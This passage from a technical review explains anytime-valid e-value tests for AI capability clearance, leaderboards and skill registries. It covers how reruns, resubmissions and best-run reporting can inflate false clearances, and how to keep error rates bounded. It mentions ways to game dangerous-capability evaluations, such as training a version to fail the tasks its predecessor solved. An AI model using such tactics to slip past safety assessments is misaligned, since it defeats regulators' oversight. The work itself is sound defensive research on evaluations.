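To estimate an agent's winnings to within one big blind using the asymptotic sequence, evaluators needed a median of 74 times as many hands with raw results as with results adjusted for luck. The reduction comes from removing luck, which cut the variance by a median factor of 54, not from replacing an ordinary interval with a confidence sequence. It also depends on using the asymptotic sequence, which had twice its nominal error rate. With the exact-type sequence, the factor was only 1.37.

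The exact-type sequence gains so little because its width also depends on the largest possible result. If results lie between −B and B, its half-width after t hands is at least 4B log(2/α)/t, however small the variance. A player can win or lose 200 big blinds in one hand, so a half-width of one big blind takes at least 2,951 hands. The effect is much smaller in capability tests. With scores between 0 and 1, the same construction can reach plus or minus 5 percentage points after 148 tasks if the scores vary little enough.

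Li and colleagues also list what an evaluator should publish so that others can check a claim based on early stopping: every result up to the stopping point, the stopping rule, the confidence level, the settings of the sequence, and the assumed limits on scores with the reason for them. An outsider can then recompute the interval without running new tests. A regulator could ask an assessor for the same information.

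### Accuracy estimates and leaderboards

Much of the recent work on language models aims to save computing time. Hsu and Shekhar's method, for example, tests every candidate accuracy, as above. When it chooses questions adaptively, it compares the e-values at the two ends of the current interval and picks questions likely to raise the slower-growing one, since discarding the candidates at the ends narrows the interval.

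Leaderboards, which rank models by average score, could matter to a regulator who asks whether a new model is more capable than those already on the market. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times. Ordinary 95% rank intervals were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the underlying test, compared with 1.6% for their anytime-valid version.

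For each ordered pair of models, their method bets that the first will outscore the second. It rules out a ranking once the average money from the bets that should lose under that ranking reaches 1/α, and it reports only what all the remaining rankings have in common. An evaluator can stop testing a model once the results settle the evaluator's question about it. On results for 395 models, identifying the top three on the MMLU benchmark took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from the cutoff.

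Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, address the narrower question of whether one particular model belongs in the top K. Their method chooses which models answer each new question. On six benchmarks with 15 models each, it needed 46% to 68% fewer model answers than Khosravi and Huo's method, even when Khosravi and Huo's method dropped models early. But the test may never end if the target model is tied with the one at the cut-off, just as a capability test may never end if the model is exactly at the threshold.

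Both methods assume that the questions arrive in random order or are independent draws. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different setting, in which evaluators run the whole benchmark repeatedly and the models' answers vary between runs. In the paper's simulations, a method that treated each question as an independent draw certified false differences when two models had equal averages but different strengths, or when results within a conversation were related. A baseline using asymptotic confidence sequences also exceeded its error limit.

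One remedy is to group related questions into blocks and make the stake on each block proportional to its share of the benchmark. A model's advantage on some blocks then can't build evidence in its favor unless it outweighs the model's disadvantage on others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 9 of 20 single runs ranked ten models differently from the 20-run ranking. The new method settled 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two complete runs, while the fastest valid alternative needed six. As with any fixed set of questions, the results apply only to those questions.

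## Combining reruns and handling resubmissions

A rerun tests the same system again, while a resubmission tests a changed version after an earlier version failed or its test ended undecided. An assessor can combine reruns with simple arithmetic, but resubmissions need an error budget that covers all the versions. Both methods work only if the assessor knows about every run, and ensuring that requires separate rules.

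### Reruns of an unchanged model

Suppose a model succeeds on 5 of 50 tasks, which gives an e-value of 6.3. The developer asks for a rerun on 50 freshly drawn tasks, and the model succeeds on 4, which gives an e-value of 14.1. Neither e-value reaches the 20 needed for clearance. By the product rule, 6.3 × 14.1 ≈ 88 is also an e-value, and it is high enough. If both runs use the same bet, the product equals the e-value from a single run with 9 successes in 100 tasks.

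A rerun therefore continues the original test, and the 5% bound covers all the runs together. A developer with a model at the threshold can order a hundred reruns and still has at most a 5% chance of ever getting it cleared, as long as the assessor starts each run from the e-value accumulated in the earlier ones.

The product rule requires new evidence in each run. Fresh random tasks normally provide it, but runs can be linked in ways the assessor can't see. The software may reuse cached answers, or two assessors working at the same time may draw many of the same tasks.

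If the runs may depend on each other in unknown ways, the assessor should average the e-values instead. The average here is 10.2, which doesn't clear the model. An average is always valid because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are related. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves that any rule that is valid under every kind of dependence gives at most some weighted average of the e-values and the number 1, with weights fixed in advance. According to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020), p-values behave in the opposite way, since independent ones are easy to combine and dependent ones are hard.

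*E-values* (2019) shows that when independent e-values are all at least 1, no valid rule for combining them gives a larger result than their product. But one poor run can cancel the evidence from a good one. If the model had succeeded on 12 of the first 50 tasks, the first e-value would be 0.021 and the product 0.30. The low product is mostly justified, because 16 successes in 100 tasks is weak evidence that the success rate is below 20%.

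An assessor who worries about a single bad run can stake only part of her money on each run. If she stakes half, the original pair of results gives (0.5 + 0.5 × 6.3) × (0.5 + 0.5 × 14.1), or about 27, which is still enough to clear the model. With 12 successes in the first run, she ends up with 3.9 instead of 0.30. She may choose the fraction based on earlier runs but must fix it before each new one.

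### Reporting only the best run

A developer can't validly report the 14.1 as the e-value and leave out the 6.3, because the larger of two e-values is not an e-value. For a model at the threshold, the e-value after one task is 1.125 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2. The larger of two such e-values is 1.125 unless both tasks are successes, so its expected value is 0.96 × 1.125 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 1.10, which is above the maximum of 1 allowed for an e-value.

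The excess grows with the number of runs. With 20 independent, open-ended runs that each start again from $1, a model at the threshold is cleared at least once almost as often as with 20 ordinary tests (64%). Dropping a bad run also raises the chance of clearing such a model, because the results determine which run is dropped. So does restarting a run that began badly, because it gives the bettor back the money she had lost.

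If someone insists on reporting the best of K runs, the assessor can divide that run's e-value by K. The best of two runs then needs an e-value of 40 to reach 20 after the correction, and the best of 20 runs needs 400. The correction is valid because the largest of K e-values can't exceed their sum, so the corrected value can't exceed their average. This also means there is little reason to use it instead of the average, which is 10.2 in the example, compared with 7.0 for the corrected best run.

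For both methods, K must be the number of runs planned at the start, not the number that took place. Suppose each run's e-value is 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, and the developer orders a second run only if the first gives 0. The average over the runs that took place is then 20 with probability 0.05 and 10 with probability 0.0475, so its expected value is about 1.48. Counting a planned run that never happens as zero avoids the problem.

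### A changed model is a new hypothesis

The null hypothesis changes when the developer retrains the model, submits a different checkpoint (a copy saved at another point in training), or adds a scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). The new null hypothesis is that the changed version succeeds on 20% of tasks or more, and the old version's results can't be used to reject it.

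If the assessor multiplied the two versions' e-values anyway, she would be testing the claim that both versions have success rates of at least 20%. Rejecting that claim shows only that at least one version is below 20%. For example, a model might succeed on 3 of 100 tasks, for an e-value of about 11,000, and then succeed on 8 of 20 with a new scaffold, for an e-value of 0.016. The product is 184, so the assessor would clear the new version even though it solved 40% of its tasks.

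The assessor therefore has to start again from $1 for each version. Each exam is then valid on its own, but the developer gets a new 5% chance of a false clearance with each one. Even an honest team that keeps adjusting a model at the threshold, without really changing its capability, will eventually get a version cleared.

Developers may also submit several checkpoints at once. Suppose three of them have e-values of 50, 30 and 6, and the regulator wants at most a 5% chance of clearing any checkpoint that is at or above the threshold. The simplest correction triples the required e-value from 20 to 60, which clears none of them. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives a better method. For each checkpoint, the assessor averages the e-values in every group of checkpoints that includes it, and clears the checkpoint if the smallest average is at least 20. The first checkpoint passes because its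 smallest average is (50 + 6)/2 = 28, but the second fails because its smallest is (30 + 6)/2 = 18. The method wrongly clears a checkpoint only if the average e-value of all the checkpoints that are really at or above the threshold reaches 20. That average is itself an e-value, so the chance of this is at most 5%.

### Twenty attempts with a useless skill

Chettupalli and Dingari simulated resubmission in their exam for agent skills. A developer kept submitting a skill with zero effect, and each submission got a new exam with new tasks. Under a betting test at the 5% level, the skill passed within five attempts 12.7% of the time and within 20 attempts 42.4% of the time. When the examiner instead rechecked an ordinary 95% confidence interval during each exam, the skill passed within 20 attempts 98.1% of the time.

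The 42.4% is lower than the 64% expected from 20 independent tests at 5%, because the useless skill passed each exam only about 2.7% of the time. That rate is below 5% because the exams had a maximum length and the betting test doesn't use its full error allowance. Even so, if the chance of a false pass is the same on every exam, a false pass becomes almost certain with enough reruns.

Their remedy treats all versions of a skill as one lineage with a single 5% error budget. Each exam gets a smaller part of the budget than the one before, and the parts add up to no more than 5%. The chance that any useless version ever passes is then at most 5%, no matter how many versions the author submits or how they use earlier results to choose the next one. In the simulation, the useless skill passed within 20 attempts 2.4% of the time.

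They also ran exams on live models. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a helpful skill for reading server logs passed after 28 pairs of runs with and without it, even though a useless placebo had already used up the first attempt in its lineage. In a separate experiment, they resubmitted the placebo five times, and the exam refused it every time. This was a weak test of the budget, because the placebo never changed whether Haiku passed a task, so any sensible exam would have refused it.

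### How to divide the budget

The division of the budget determines how much evidence each later attempt needs. An attempt with half the budget needs an e-value of 40, and one with a hundredth needs 2,000. The table applies four rules to the running example. The figures in brackets show roughly how many tasks it takes to clear a version with a true success rate of 10%.

| Attempt | Fixed reset: 5% each time | Halving: ½, ¼, ⅛ ... of the budget | Shares in proportion to 1/k² | Shares in proportion to 1/k^1.6 |
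|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (82) | 40 (101) | 33 (95) | 46 (104) |
| 2 | 20 (82) | 80 (119) | 132 (133) | 139 (134) |
| 5 | 20 (82) | 640 (176) | 822 (183) | 600 (174) |
| 10 | 20 (82) | 20,480 (271) | 3,290 (221) | 1,820 (205) |
| 20 | 20 (82) | 21 million (459) | 13,200 (259) | 5,520 (235) |

The required e-values are large, but evidence accumulates exponentially, so the number of tasks grows much more slowly than the e-value. Under halving, each further attempt adds about 19 tasks. Under the other two spending rules, each attempt adds fewer tasks than the one before. Chettupalli and Dingari use the shares in the last column. A regulator that allows at most 20 attempts could also divide the budget equally, and each attempt would then need an e-value of 400, or about 163 tasks.

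Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use shares proportional to 1/k² for a related problem. Their "AI analysts" are agents that run statistical tests, and developers keep changing the agents' prompts, tools and models. Before developers deploy a new version, the method checks on newly simulated data that the version doesn't make too many false findings. They prove that the probability of ever deploying a version with too high an error rate stays within a preset limit, however many updates there are. The number of simulated datasets needed to approve a good update grows only logarithmically with the number of updates so far.

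They tested this on two analysts, one assessing whether drug products are equivalent and one deciding whether to launch product features. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten successive updates in each run. Without validation, error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, against a target of 5%. With validation, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the analysts kept 82% and 96% of the power that an ideal choice of valid updates would have achieved.

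Sun and colleagues also show why each version needs new data. A version that copied a reliable method's answers on every stored test case would always pass the stored benchmark, even if it made false findings on everything else. Similarly, in a capability assessment, a developer who learns which tasks the last version solved could train the next version to fail just those. Spending the budget more slowly would not help, because the tasks would no longer represent the wider class.

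### What an honest developer pays

If a developer's first few versions are at or above the threshold and a later one is safely below it, the lineage budget makes that later version's exam longer. Chettupalli and Dingari prove how much longer it has to be on average.

If attempt k gets a share qₖ of the budget, it needs an e-value of 1/(α × qₖ). The logarithm of this is log(1/α) + log(1/qₖ). The first term is the cost of an ordinary exam and the second is the cost of protection. At the running example's growth rate of 0.037 per task, protection takes about log(1/qₖ)/0.037 extra tasks. If honest developers first reach a safe version at attempt k with probability πₖ, the average extra cost is

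[π₁ log(1/q₁) + π₂ log(1/q₂) + ...] / 0.037.

The shares can't add up to more than 1, and under that constraint the sum is smallest when each share qₖ equals πₖ. The sum then equals the entropy of the number of attempts, a standard measure of how unpredictable that number is. The entropy is zero if everyone succeeds on the same known attempt. If half of developers succeed on the first attempt, a quarter on the second and so on, it is 1.39, which comes to about 38 extra tasks. Halving the share with each attempt is the best rule for those developers, but a bad one where many honest developers need ten attempts.

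A regulator that guesses the pattern wrongly adds further tasks to the exam. The number added equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its shares from the true probabilities, divided by the growth rate. The increase is often modest. For the median helpful skill in a public benchmark, an ordinary exam takes about 49 paired tasks. If authors need three attempts on average, with a constant chance of success each time, protection requires at least 31 more tasks. Chettupalli and Dingari's own shares require 35 more. An author who always succeeds on the first attempt still needs about 14 extra tasks, although the entropy is zero, because the regulator must reserve part of the budget for other authors.

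The theorem's lower limit applies only to exams whose rules are fixed before the lineage begins, so a scheme that carries evidence from one version to the next might do better. It also assumes that developers can't see an exam's tasks before choosing what to submit. In one simulation, a developer who could see them got up to 39% below the limit. Finally, the limit counts only the successful version's exam, though developers who fail often use more tasks on their failed versions. In another simulation, where developers needed three attempts on average, the failed versions used 758 paired tasks per lineage and the successful one used 470.

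### Controlling the share of false clearances

A lineage budget limits the chance of any false clearance among a developer's versions. Other rules limit the proportion of clearances that are false, which lets a developer or a registry keep testing without making each exam much harder. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) compares the two approaches for AI systems that regulators certify, withdraw and certify again.

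One such rule is α-investing. The developer starts with a small error allowance and uses some of it on each exam. Passing an exam increases the allowance, and failing one reduces it. The rule limits the expected number of false certifications divided by the sum of the expected number of all certifications and a constant slightly below 1.

deVadoss simulated 24 successive certifications of a system that must fail on less than 5% of cases, using a sample of 400 cases each time. The system was acceptable, with a 2% failure rate, 70% of the time. Otherwise it was exactly at the 5% limit.

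| Rule | Error it controls | At least one false certification | Acceptable systems certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | Chance of any false certification | 1% | 21% |
| Fixed reset | None across attempts | 23% | 94% |
| α-investing | Approximate share of certifications that are false | 34% | 92% |

Halving the allowance at each attempt certified almost no systems after the fifteenth. By then the allowance was so small that a system needed a nearly perfect sample, and a system with a 2% failure rate has only a 0.03% chance of no failures in 400 cases. The fixed sample size is part of the problem. With a betting test that can continue, an acceptable system would typically need about 1,100 cases at the fifteenth attempt, which is many more cases, but feasible.

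deVadoss regards α-investing as a way to keep certification going while controlling a quantity that regulators arguably care about. His simulation doesn't show much advantage over the fixed reset, though. α-investing produced at least one false certification more often, and its measured share of false certifications was also higher, at 2.7% against 1.6%. Its guarantee would matter more if most submissions were bad, because repeated failures would then use up the developer's stock, whereas a fixed reset never runs out.

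For dangerous capabilities, α-investing creates an awkward incentive, because a developer could gain allowance by getting a series of harmless models cleared and then use it on a doubtful one. A lineage budget is the better fit if a single false clearance could do serious harm, since keeping the proportion of false clearances low is then not enough.

### Why a large registry pays little extra

Chettupalli and Dingari combine a lineage budget with a limit on false discoveries across a whole registry of skills. For the registry limit, they use e-LOND, which sets a level for each exam when it starts. This level falls with the number of exams the registry has already held and rises with the number of skills it has admitted. The exam uses the stricter of the registry's level and the lineage's.

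Suppose a skill's first exam is the registry's fiftieth, and five earlier skills have passed. The lineage budget would allow a level of 2.2%, which needs an e-value of 46. The registry-wide rule allows only 0.025%, which needs an e-value of about 4,000, so the lineage budget makes no difference. In their simulations of lineages that began after at least 50 exams, the lineage budget determined the level in at most 0.52% of exams, and the choice of shares changed the cost of the successful exam by less than 0.5%.

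So protection against resubmission reduces statistical power very little only because the registry already applies stricter error control. In a separate simulation of 200 candidate skills, 80% of them useless, e-LOND cut the share of false admissions from 10.1% to 0.1%, but the share of helpful skills that passed fell from 95% to 82%. A regulator of frontier models may hold only a few dozen exams in its first years. It would bear most of the loss of power from correcting for resubmissions within a lineage, and might not want registry-wide control at all.

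Testing at levels this strict also takes far more data than current skill benchmarks collect. One benchmark has 10 paired results for each combination of skill and agent. None of its 392 combinations passed any betting test, and the largest e-value was 7.6. Another has 18 paired results for each of 87 skills. Testing each skill separately at 5% admitted 17, but e-LOND admitted 2.4 on average, with the number depending on the order in which the skills arrived. The effects were often real, since a one-off analysis with fixed samples certified 21 skills, and skills certified on half of the data usually helped on the other half. But there was too little evidence per skill for a test that has to remain valid under early stopping and as the registry grows.

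### Who decides what counts as the same lineage

A lineage budget doesn't constrain a developer who can start a new lineage whenever the budget runs low. Chettupalli and Dingari link submissions by the submitting author's cryptographic key, the type of task and the similarity of the skills. They call this linking rule a policy choice that is separate from the statistics, and note that an author with several identities can evade it unless the registry verifies identities or requires a deposit. Starting an exam uses up an attempt, even if the author abandons the exam.

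deVadoss suggests giving each firm one budget, which it can divide among its deployments as it likes. Splitting one product into ten then gains nothing. The regulator has to know which firm is behind each deployment, and a large developer with many unrelated models would have to meet a very strict level for each of them.

The regulator also has to decide which changes require a new exam. deVadoss counts any change to the model version, prompts, tools, memory or resource limits as a "substantial modification", the EU AI Act's term for a change that triggers a new assessment. Sun and colleagues allow some exceptions. Under their method, a developer can replace the underlying language model without another check if the analyst can only follow a fixed set of procedures and the method has validated all of them together. It is hard to see an equivalent for dangerous capabilities, because a new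 model or scaffold may succeed in ways that nobody listed.

A developer benefits from answering these two questions in opposite ways. It will want to call a new version the same system if an earlier version has a high e-value, to keep the evidence, but a new system if earlier versions have used up the budget, to get another 5%. The regulator should therefore set both rules before the first exam. For example, it could require a new test after any change that might affect performance, but count every version built from the same base model against the same budget.

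## The cost in power and sample size

A developer who wants the freedom to stop and rerun has a lower chance of clearing a model that really is below the threshold in a given number of tasks. With 100 tasks, the ordinary test clears a model with a true success rate of 10% about 88% of the time, while the running e-value reaches 20 within those 100 tasks about 73% of the time. How much this 15-point loss of power matters depends mostly on whether testing has to end at task 100.

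### Where the power goes

The ordinary test uses its whole error allowance at task 100, where it clears a model at the 20% threshold 4.7% of the time. The e-value test has to spread the same allowance over every task, including tasks that may never be run. For a model exactly at the threshold, the e-value has about a 3.4% chance of reaching 20 by task 100. The test reserves another 1.3 percentage points in case the developer continues past task 100, and that part goes unused if the developer doesn't. The 3.4% is spread over all the tasks up to 100, which is why the limit at task 100 is 10 successes instead of 13.

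The remaining 0.3 points of the 5% go to overshoot, because the bettor's money usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

Stopping at a maximum sample size also wastes evidence. An assessor who runs out of tasks with an e-value of 12 has most of the evidence she needs to reject the null hypothesis, but she can't use it. In an example from *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025), the power of a sequential test rises from 79% to 84% if it may use a random draw at the last observation, with a higher chance of rejection the closer the e-value is to its threshold. A regulator would be unlikely to clear a model on a random draw, but the gain shows how much power is lost when the leftover evidence goes unused.

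Not knowing the true effect can reduce power much more. In Koning and van Meer's example, 100 observations come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 1, and the null hypothesis is that the mean is 0. The z-test, the ordinary fixed-sample test for this problem, rejects the null hypothesis 91% of the time. A running likelihood ratio designed for a mean of 0.3 rejects it 79% of the time. If the likelihood ratio uses an estimate of the mean from earlier observations instead, its power falls to 47%.

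In this example, the sequential guarantee lowers power by 12 points, and not knowing the effect size lowers it by another 32. The 32-point loss is for a crude way of learning the effect size, which bets on the best-fitting mean so far. After one or two observations that mean can be far from the truth, and the early bets lose money. Splitting the stake between two planning rates, as described earlier, usually loses much less power.

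### Average and maximum sample size

Unlike a fixed test, which has one sample size, an anytime-valid test has two: the average number of tasks it uses and the number that must be available in case the evidence builds slowly.

In the running example, a fixed test needs about 83 tasks for 80% power against a true rate of 10%. The e-value test needs about 82 on average if testing can continue as long as necessary. But roughly 150 tasks must be available for the e-value to have an 80% chance of being above 20 at the last task. This figure comes from a normal approximation that ignores earlier crossings. It is too high for an assessor who checks as she goes, because she can also clear the model in runs where the e-value passes 20 and later falls back. If she checks after every task, 115 tasks are enough for 80% power.

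| Test of a model with a 10% success rate | Tasks available | Average tasks used | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83 | 83 | 80% |
| E-value, checked only after the last task | 150 | 150 | 80% |
| E-value, checked after every task | 115 | 71 | 81% |
| E-value, checked after every task | 150 | 76 | 90% |
| E-value, no maximum | No limit | 82 | 100% |

To get about the same power as the ordinary test, the developer has to set aside nearly 40% more tasks, but on average uses fewer than the ordinary test does. Half of all runs end by task 67. The saving applies only to models below the threshold. A model exactly at the 20% threshold uses all 115 tasks about 96% of the time.

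*Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy, 2023) reports the same pattern in a harder problem. Its simulations tested whether one variable helps to predict a yes-or-no outcome once other variables are taken into account. The anytime-valid test needed a larger planned maximum sample size than the fixed-sample tests, but on average it used no more data and sometimes less. The paper also cites similar earlier results for the t-test, comparisons of two proportions and survival data.

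Which test needs fewer observations can depend on whether we compare average or maximum sample sizes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) develops sequential tests for regression. In one simulation, a fixed test at the 1% level needed 2,676 observations for a power of 0.95. The sequential test had a power of only 0.73 when it was used just once, at observation 2,676. When it was run as intended, with a check after every observation and no maximum, it rejected the false null hypothesis after an average of 1,806 observations and was certain to reject it eventually.

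That simulation also favored the fixed test, because it was planned for exactly the true effect. When Lindon and colleagues doubled the true effect and left the plans unchanged, the sequential test needed 515 observations on average, while the fixed test still needed all 2,676. A fixed test planned for the larger effect would have needed only about 670. Underestimating the effect therefore makes a fixed test use more observations than necessary, though it doesn't reduce power. A developer whose model turns out to be much safer than expected would likewise need fewer observations with a sequential test.

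### Comparison with planned looks

Group sequential designs, which divide the error allowance among planned looks, are a stronger alternative to e-value tests than the fixed test is, because they can also stop early. In *E-Values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a trial in which 30% of patients respond to the control treatment and 45% to the new one. The trial had up to 200 patients per arm, 20 equally spaced looks and a one-sided significance level of 2.5%. Over 50,000 simulated trials, the group sequential design detected the effect 86.1% of the time and the e-value test 72.3% of the time.

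The group sequential design achieved this with about the same number of patients as the e-value test, around 140 per arm on average. The e-value test gave a false positive in 1.2% of trials with no effect, less than half of the 2.5% allowed. In 14.1% of the trials with a real effect, only the group sequential design found it, and in 0.2% only the e-value test did.

Sokolova and Sokolov repeated the comparison for 18 combinations of response rates and numbers of looks. The gap ranged from 1.6 to 28.5 percentage points. The table shows six of the combinations, all with 20 looks.

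| Response rate, control and new treatment | E-value test | Group sequential design |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 61.9% | 78.5% |
| 10% and 25% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
| 10% and 30% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 30% and 40% | 29.2% | 53.3% |
| 30% and 45% | 71.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% and 50% | 91.8% | 97.9% |

The gap in power between an e-value test and a fixed-sample test is small when the effect is large, because almost any test then detects it. The gap is widest when the trial is so small for the effect that even the fixed-sample test detects it only about half the time. An extreme case is a simulation based on the RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone for Covid-19, with death rates of 25.7% and 22.9% and 2,000 patients per arm. The e-value test detected the difference in 31.4% of simulated trials. By the usual normal approximation, a fixed-sample test would have detected it in about 54%.

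These figures assume a well-chosen stake. In the main design, the best stake was 0.31 of the bettor's money on each pair of patients. Power was 72% at that stake, 12% at a stake of 0.10, and 59% at 0.50.

Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses under continuous monitoring. With a look after every pair of patients, the e-value test's power rose to 75.0% and the group sequential design's fell to 10.0%. They attribute the fall to the boundary, which must become extremely strict to allow for so many looks.

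This reversal is probably an artifact, because the group sequential boundary in that simulation was miscalibrated, with a false positive rate of 4.3% against a target of 2.5%. The boundary was very strict early on and relaxed later, in the style of O'Brien and Fleming. For a boundary of this shape, the standard large-sample calculation gives a power of about 86% under continuous monitoring, almost the same as with 20 looks. A likely cause of the miscalibration is that the test statistic is unreliable when it is based on only a handful of patients. The finding that frequent checks help the e-value test is more dependable. Its power was 68.6% with 5 looks, 72.3% with 20 and 75.0% with 200.

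In simulations by Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy, group sequential tests with 20 looks had more power than the e-value test when the effect was weak, but they rejected true null hypotheses 6% to 7% of the time at a nominal 5%. For stronger effects, the e-value test came very close to Pocock's design and tended to do better than O'Brien and Fleming's. Overall, a group sequential design usually has more power if the maximum sample size is fixed and the calibration is sound.

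### The claim that anytime validity is free

Koning and van Meer argue that the loss of power is avoidable. They show how to turn any valid test planned for N observations into an anytime-valid test that gives the same answer after observation N.

The method is to track the probability that the planned test will end in rejection, given the results so far and assuming that the null hypothesis is true. In the 100-task test that clears a model with 13 or fewer successes, a model with a true success rate of 20% starts with a 4.7% chance of being cleared. A model with 5 successes after 50 tasks will be cleared if it succeeds on no more than 8 of the remaining 50, which has a probability of 31% at a true rate of 20%. At the same true rate, the probability of being cleared is 80% with 8 successes after 80 tasks, 99.4% with 8 after 90, and either 100% or zero after task 100.

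If the true rate is exactly 20%, the expected next value of this probability equals its current value, so dividing it by its starting value of 0.047 gives a test martingale. In betting terms, the assessor has put her whole stake on the model having a total score of 13 or lower after task 100, and she is tracking the fair price of that bet.

This version of the test has 88% power at task 100, the same as the ordinary test, but it hardly ever saves tasks. If the assessor clears a model only when the conditional probability is exactly 100%, she has to wait until even success on every remaining task could not bring the total above 13. For a model that has succeeded on 10 tasks, this happens at task 97.

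To stop much earlier, the assessor has to accept a conditional probability of rejection somewhat below 100%. Medical statisticians have called this stochastic curtailment since work by Lan and colleagues in 1982. If the planned test has a false rejection rate of α, and the assessor rejects as soon as the conditional probability reaches γ, the overall rate is at most α/γ by Ville's inequality.

In the running example, early stopping of this kind loses no power, because every model that the ordinary test would clear is cleared by task 100 at the latest. The 100-task test has a false clearance rate of 4.7%, since raising the cut-off to 14 would take it above 5%. The assessor can therefore clear a model once the conditional probability of clearance reaches 94% and keep the false clearance rate within 5%, because 0.047/0.94 is 0.05. With 6 successes after 80 tasks the probability is 97%, so she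 can stop there.

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, develop this approach for a wide range of tests. They suggest lowering the planned test's significance level from 5% to 4.75% and stopping when the conditional probability reaches 95%. The maximum sample has to grow by about 2% to make up for the stricter level. They compared three tests of a normal mean whose true value was 0.13, with 500 observations for the fixed test and 510 for the other two. Power was 0.90 for the fixed test, 0.91 for their predictive test and 0.44 for an e-process.

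The e-process in this comparison was poorly matched to the true effect. Holmes and Walker describe it as a bet spread over positive and negative means with a standard deviation of 1, nearly eight times the true mean. Under the tuning rule given earlier for normal mixtures, that standard deviation suits a test of about 8 observations. A likelihood ratio designed for the true mean would have had a power of about 79%, close to Koning and van Meer's figure. Holmes and Walker's statement that existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample is therefore too pessimistic for an assessor who has a reasonable idea of the effect, since the running example needs only about 40% more.

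The predictive test also saves observations. With a maximum of 500, it stopped after an average of 384 when the true mean was 0.13. A lower stopping threshold saves more but reduces power. At a threshold of 10%, the average fell to 244 observations and the power to 0.82. Holmes and Walker also applied the method to the International Stroke Trial, comparing patients who were given aspirin with those who were not, 19,397 in total. When they took the outcomes in the order they became available, the conditional probability passed 95% after 7 months of a 15-month period.

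"Free" is therefore accurate for power at the planned end. Holmes and Walker prove that, for a normal mean, a test based on the α/γ bound that can stop early always has slightly less power than the fixed test of the same size. The capability test avoids this loss only because successes come in whole numbers, which leaves some of its error allowance unused.

### What the free test assumes

The conditional probability is about the final decision, so it exists only if someone fixes N, and with it the last task, before testing starts. It can't be calculated for an open-ended test, which has no planned final decision.

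The assessor must also be able to calculate how future results would behave under the null hypothesis. This is easy for pass-or-fail tasks and a null hypothesis of "20% or more", because clearance is most likely when the true rate is exactly 20%, and the calculation at 20% therefore covers every higher rate. The calculation is harder for graded scores. The bets described earlier require only the average score, but the conditional probability depends on the full distribution of scores, which the null hypothesis does not specify.

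Comparing a model with and without a safeguard raises a similar problem, because the null hypothesis doesn't specify the success rate that the two versions share. Koning and van Meer acknowledge that it is not always clear how to build the sequential test when the null hypothesis contains many distributions. One simple construction is valid but useless, because it stays at zero or at α until the last observation and so gives no answer before then.

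Holmes and Walker estimate unknown quantities from the data so far and then find the stopping threshold by simulation. This controls how often the test falsely rejects up to observation N, provided that the simulation represents the null hypothesis well. But the resulting conditional probability is no longer a martingale in general, so dividing it by its starting value does not give an e-value. An assessor could not safely multiply the resulting ratio by evidence from a later batch.

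### What is left when the planned test fails

Suppose the model succeeds on 14 of the 100 tasks. The conditional probability is now zero, and the assessor has no error allowance left. Koning and van Meer show that she can use the current conditional probability as the level for a new test, but a test at level zero can never reject, even if the developer offers another thousand tasks.

With the betting test, 14 successes in 100 tasks give an e-value of 1.5. That is weak evidence, but the assessor can add to it by running more tasks. If the model's true success rate is 10%, she will need about 70 more on average to reach an e-value of 20. The betting test gives up some power at task 100 so that she can continue in this way.

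The free test does allow a change of plan before the last task. Suppose the model has 12 successes after 90 tasks. It will pass if it succeeds on at most 1 of the last 10, which a model with a true rate of 20%, the threshold, does 38% of the time. The assessor may replace those 10 tasks with any new test whose false clearance rate is at most 38%. She could run 50 tasks and clear the model if it succeeds on 8 or fewer, which a model at the threshold does 31% of the time. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass the original last 10 tasks 74% of the time and the new 50 tasks 94% of the time. The developer can gain this advantage only by asking for the extension before the test has failed.

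An assessor who expects a request for more tasks can reserve part of the allowed error rate for them. She could clear the model at task 100 only if it has 12 or fewer successes, and otherwise test a new batch at a level of 2.5%. The overall false clearance rate stays just under 5%. Here too, the option to continue lowers power at the planned end, in this case from 88% to 80% at task 100. The new batch has to produce an e-value of 40, which takes about 101 tasks on average for a model with a 10% success rate.

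A slight loss of power at the planned end of a study can be worth accepting in return for being able to reject the null hypothesis earlier or later. Van Meer and Koning (2025) make this trade for policy evaluation in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*. In their simulations the loss was limited, especially when they had specified the expected effect accurately. A capability assessor whose developer controls the budget has more reason to make this trade than a trial statistician whose funding ends on a known date.

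### Planning the number of tasks

An assessor who uses the betting test should agree with the developer on the expected number of tasks and the number to hold in reserve. The table gives both for the 20% threshold at the 5% level, assuming that the planning rate is correct and that she checks after every task.

| True success rate | Ordinary test, 80% power | E-value test, average with no maximum | E-value test, maximum for 80% power |
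|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 tasks | 32 | 45 |
| 10% | 83 | 82 | 115 |
| 15% | 368 | 358 | 515 |

For other thresholds and levels, she can work through the following steps.

1. Choose a planning rate from earlier models or a small pilot run. Pilot tasks used to choose the bet should not count towards the test.
2. Calculate the growth rate at that planning rate and divide log(1/α) by it, which gives the approximate average number of tasks. Sokolova and Sokolov use the same formula for trials. At the 1% level, the average for a model at 10% rises from 82 to about 126.
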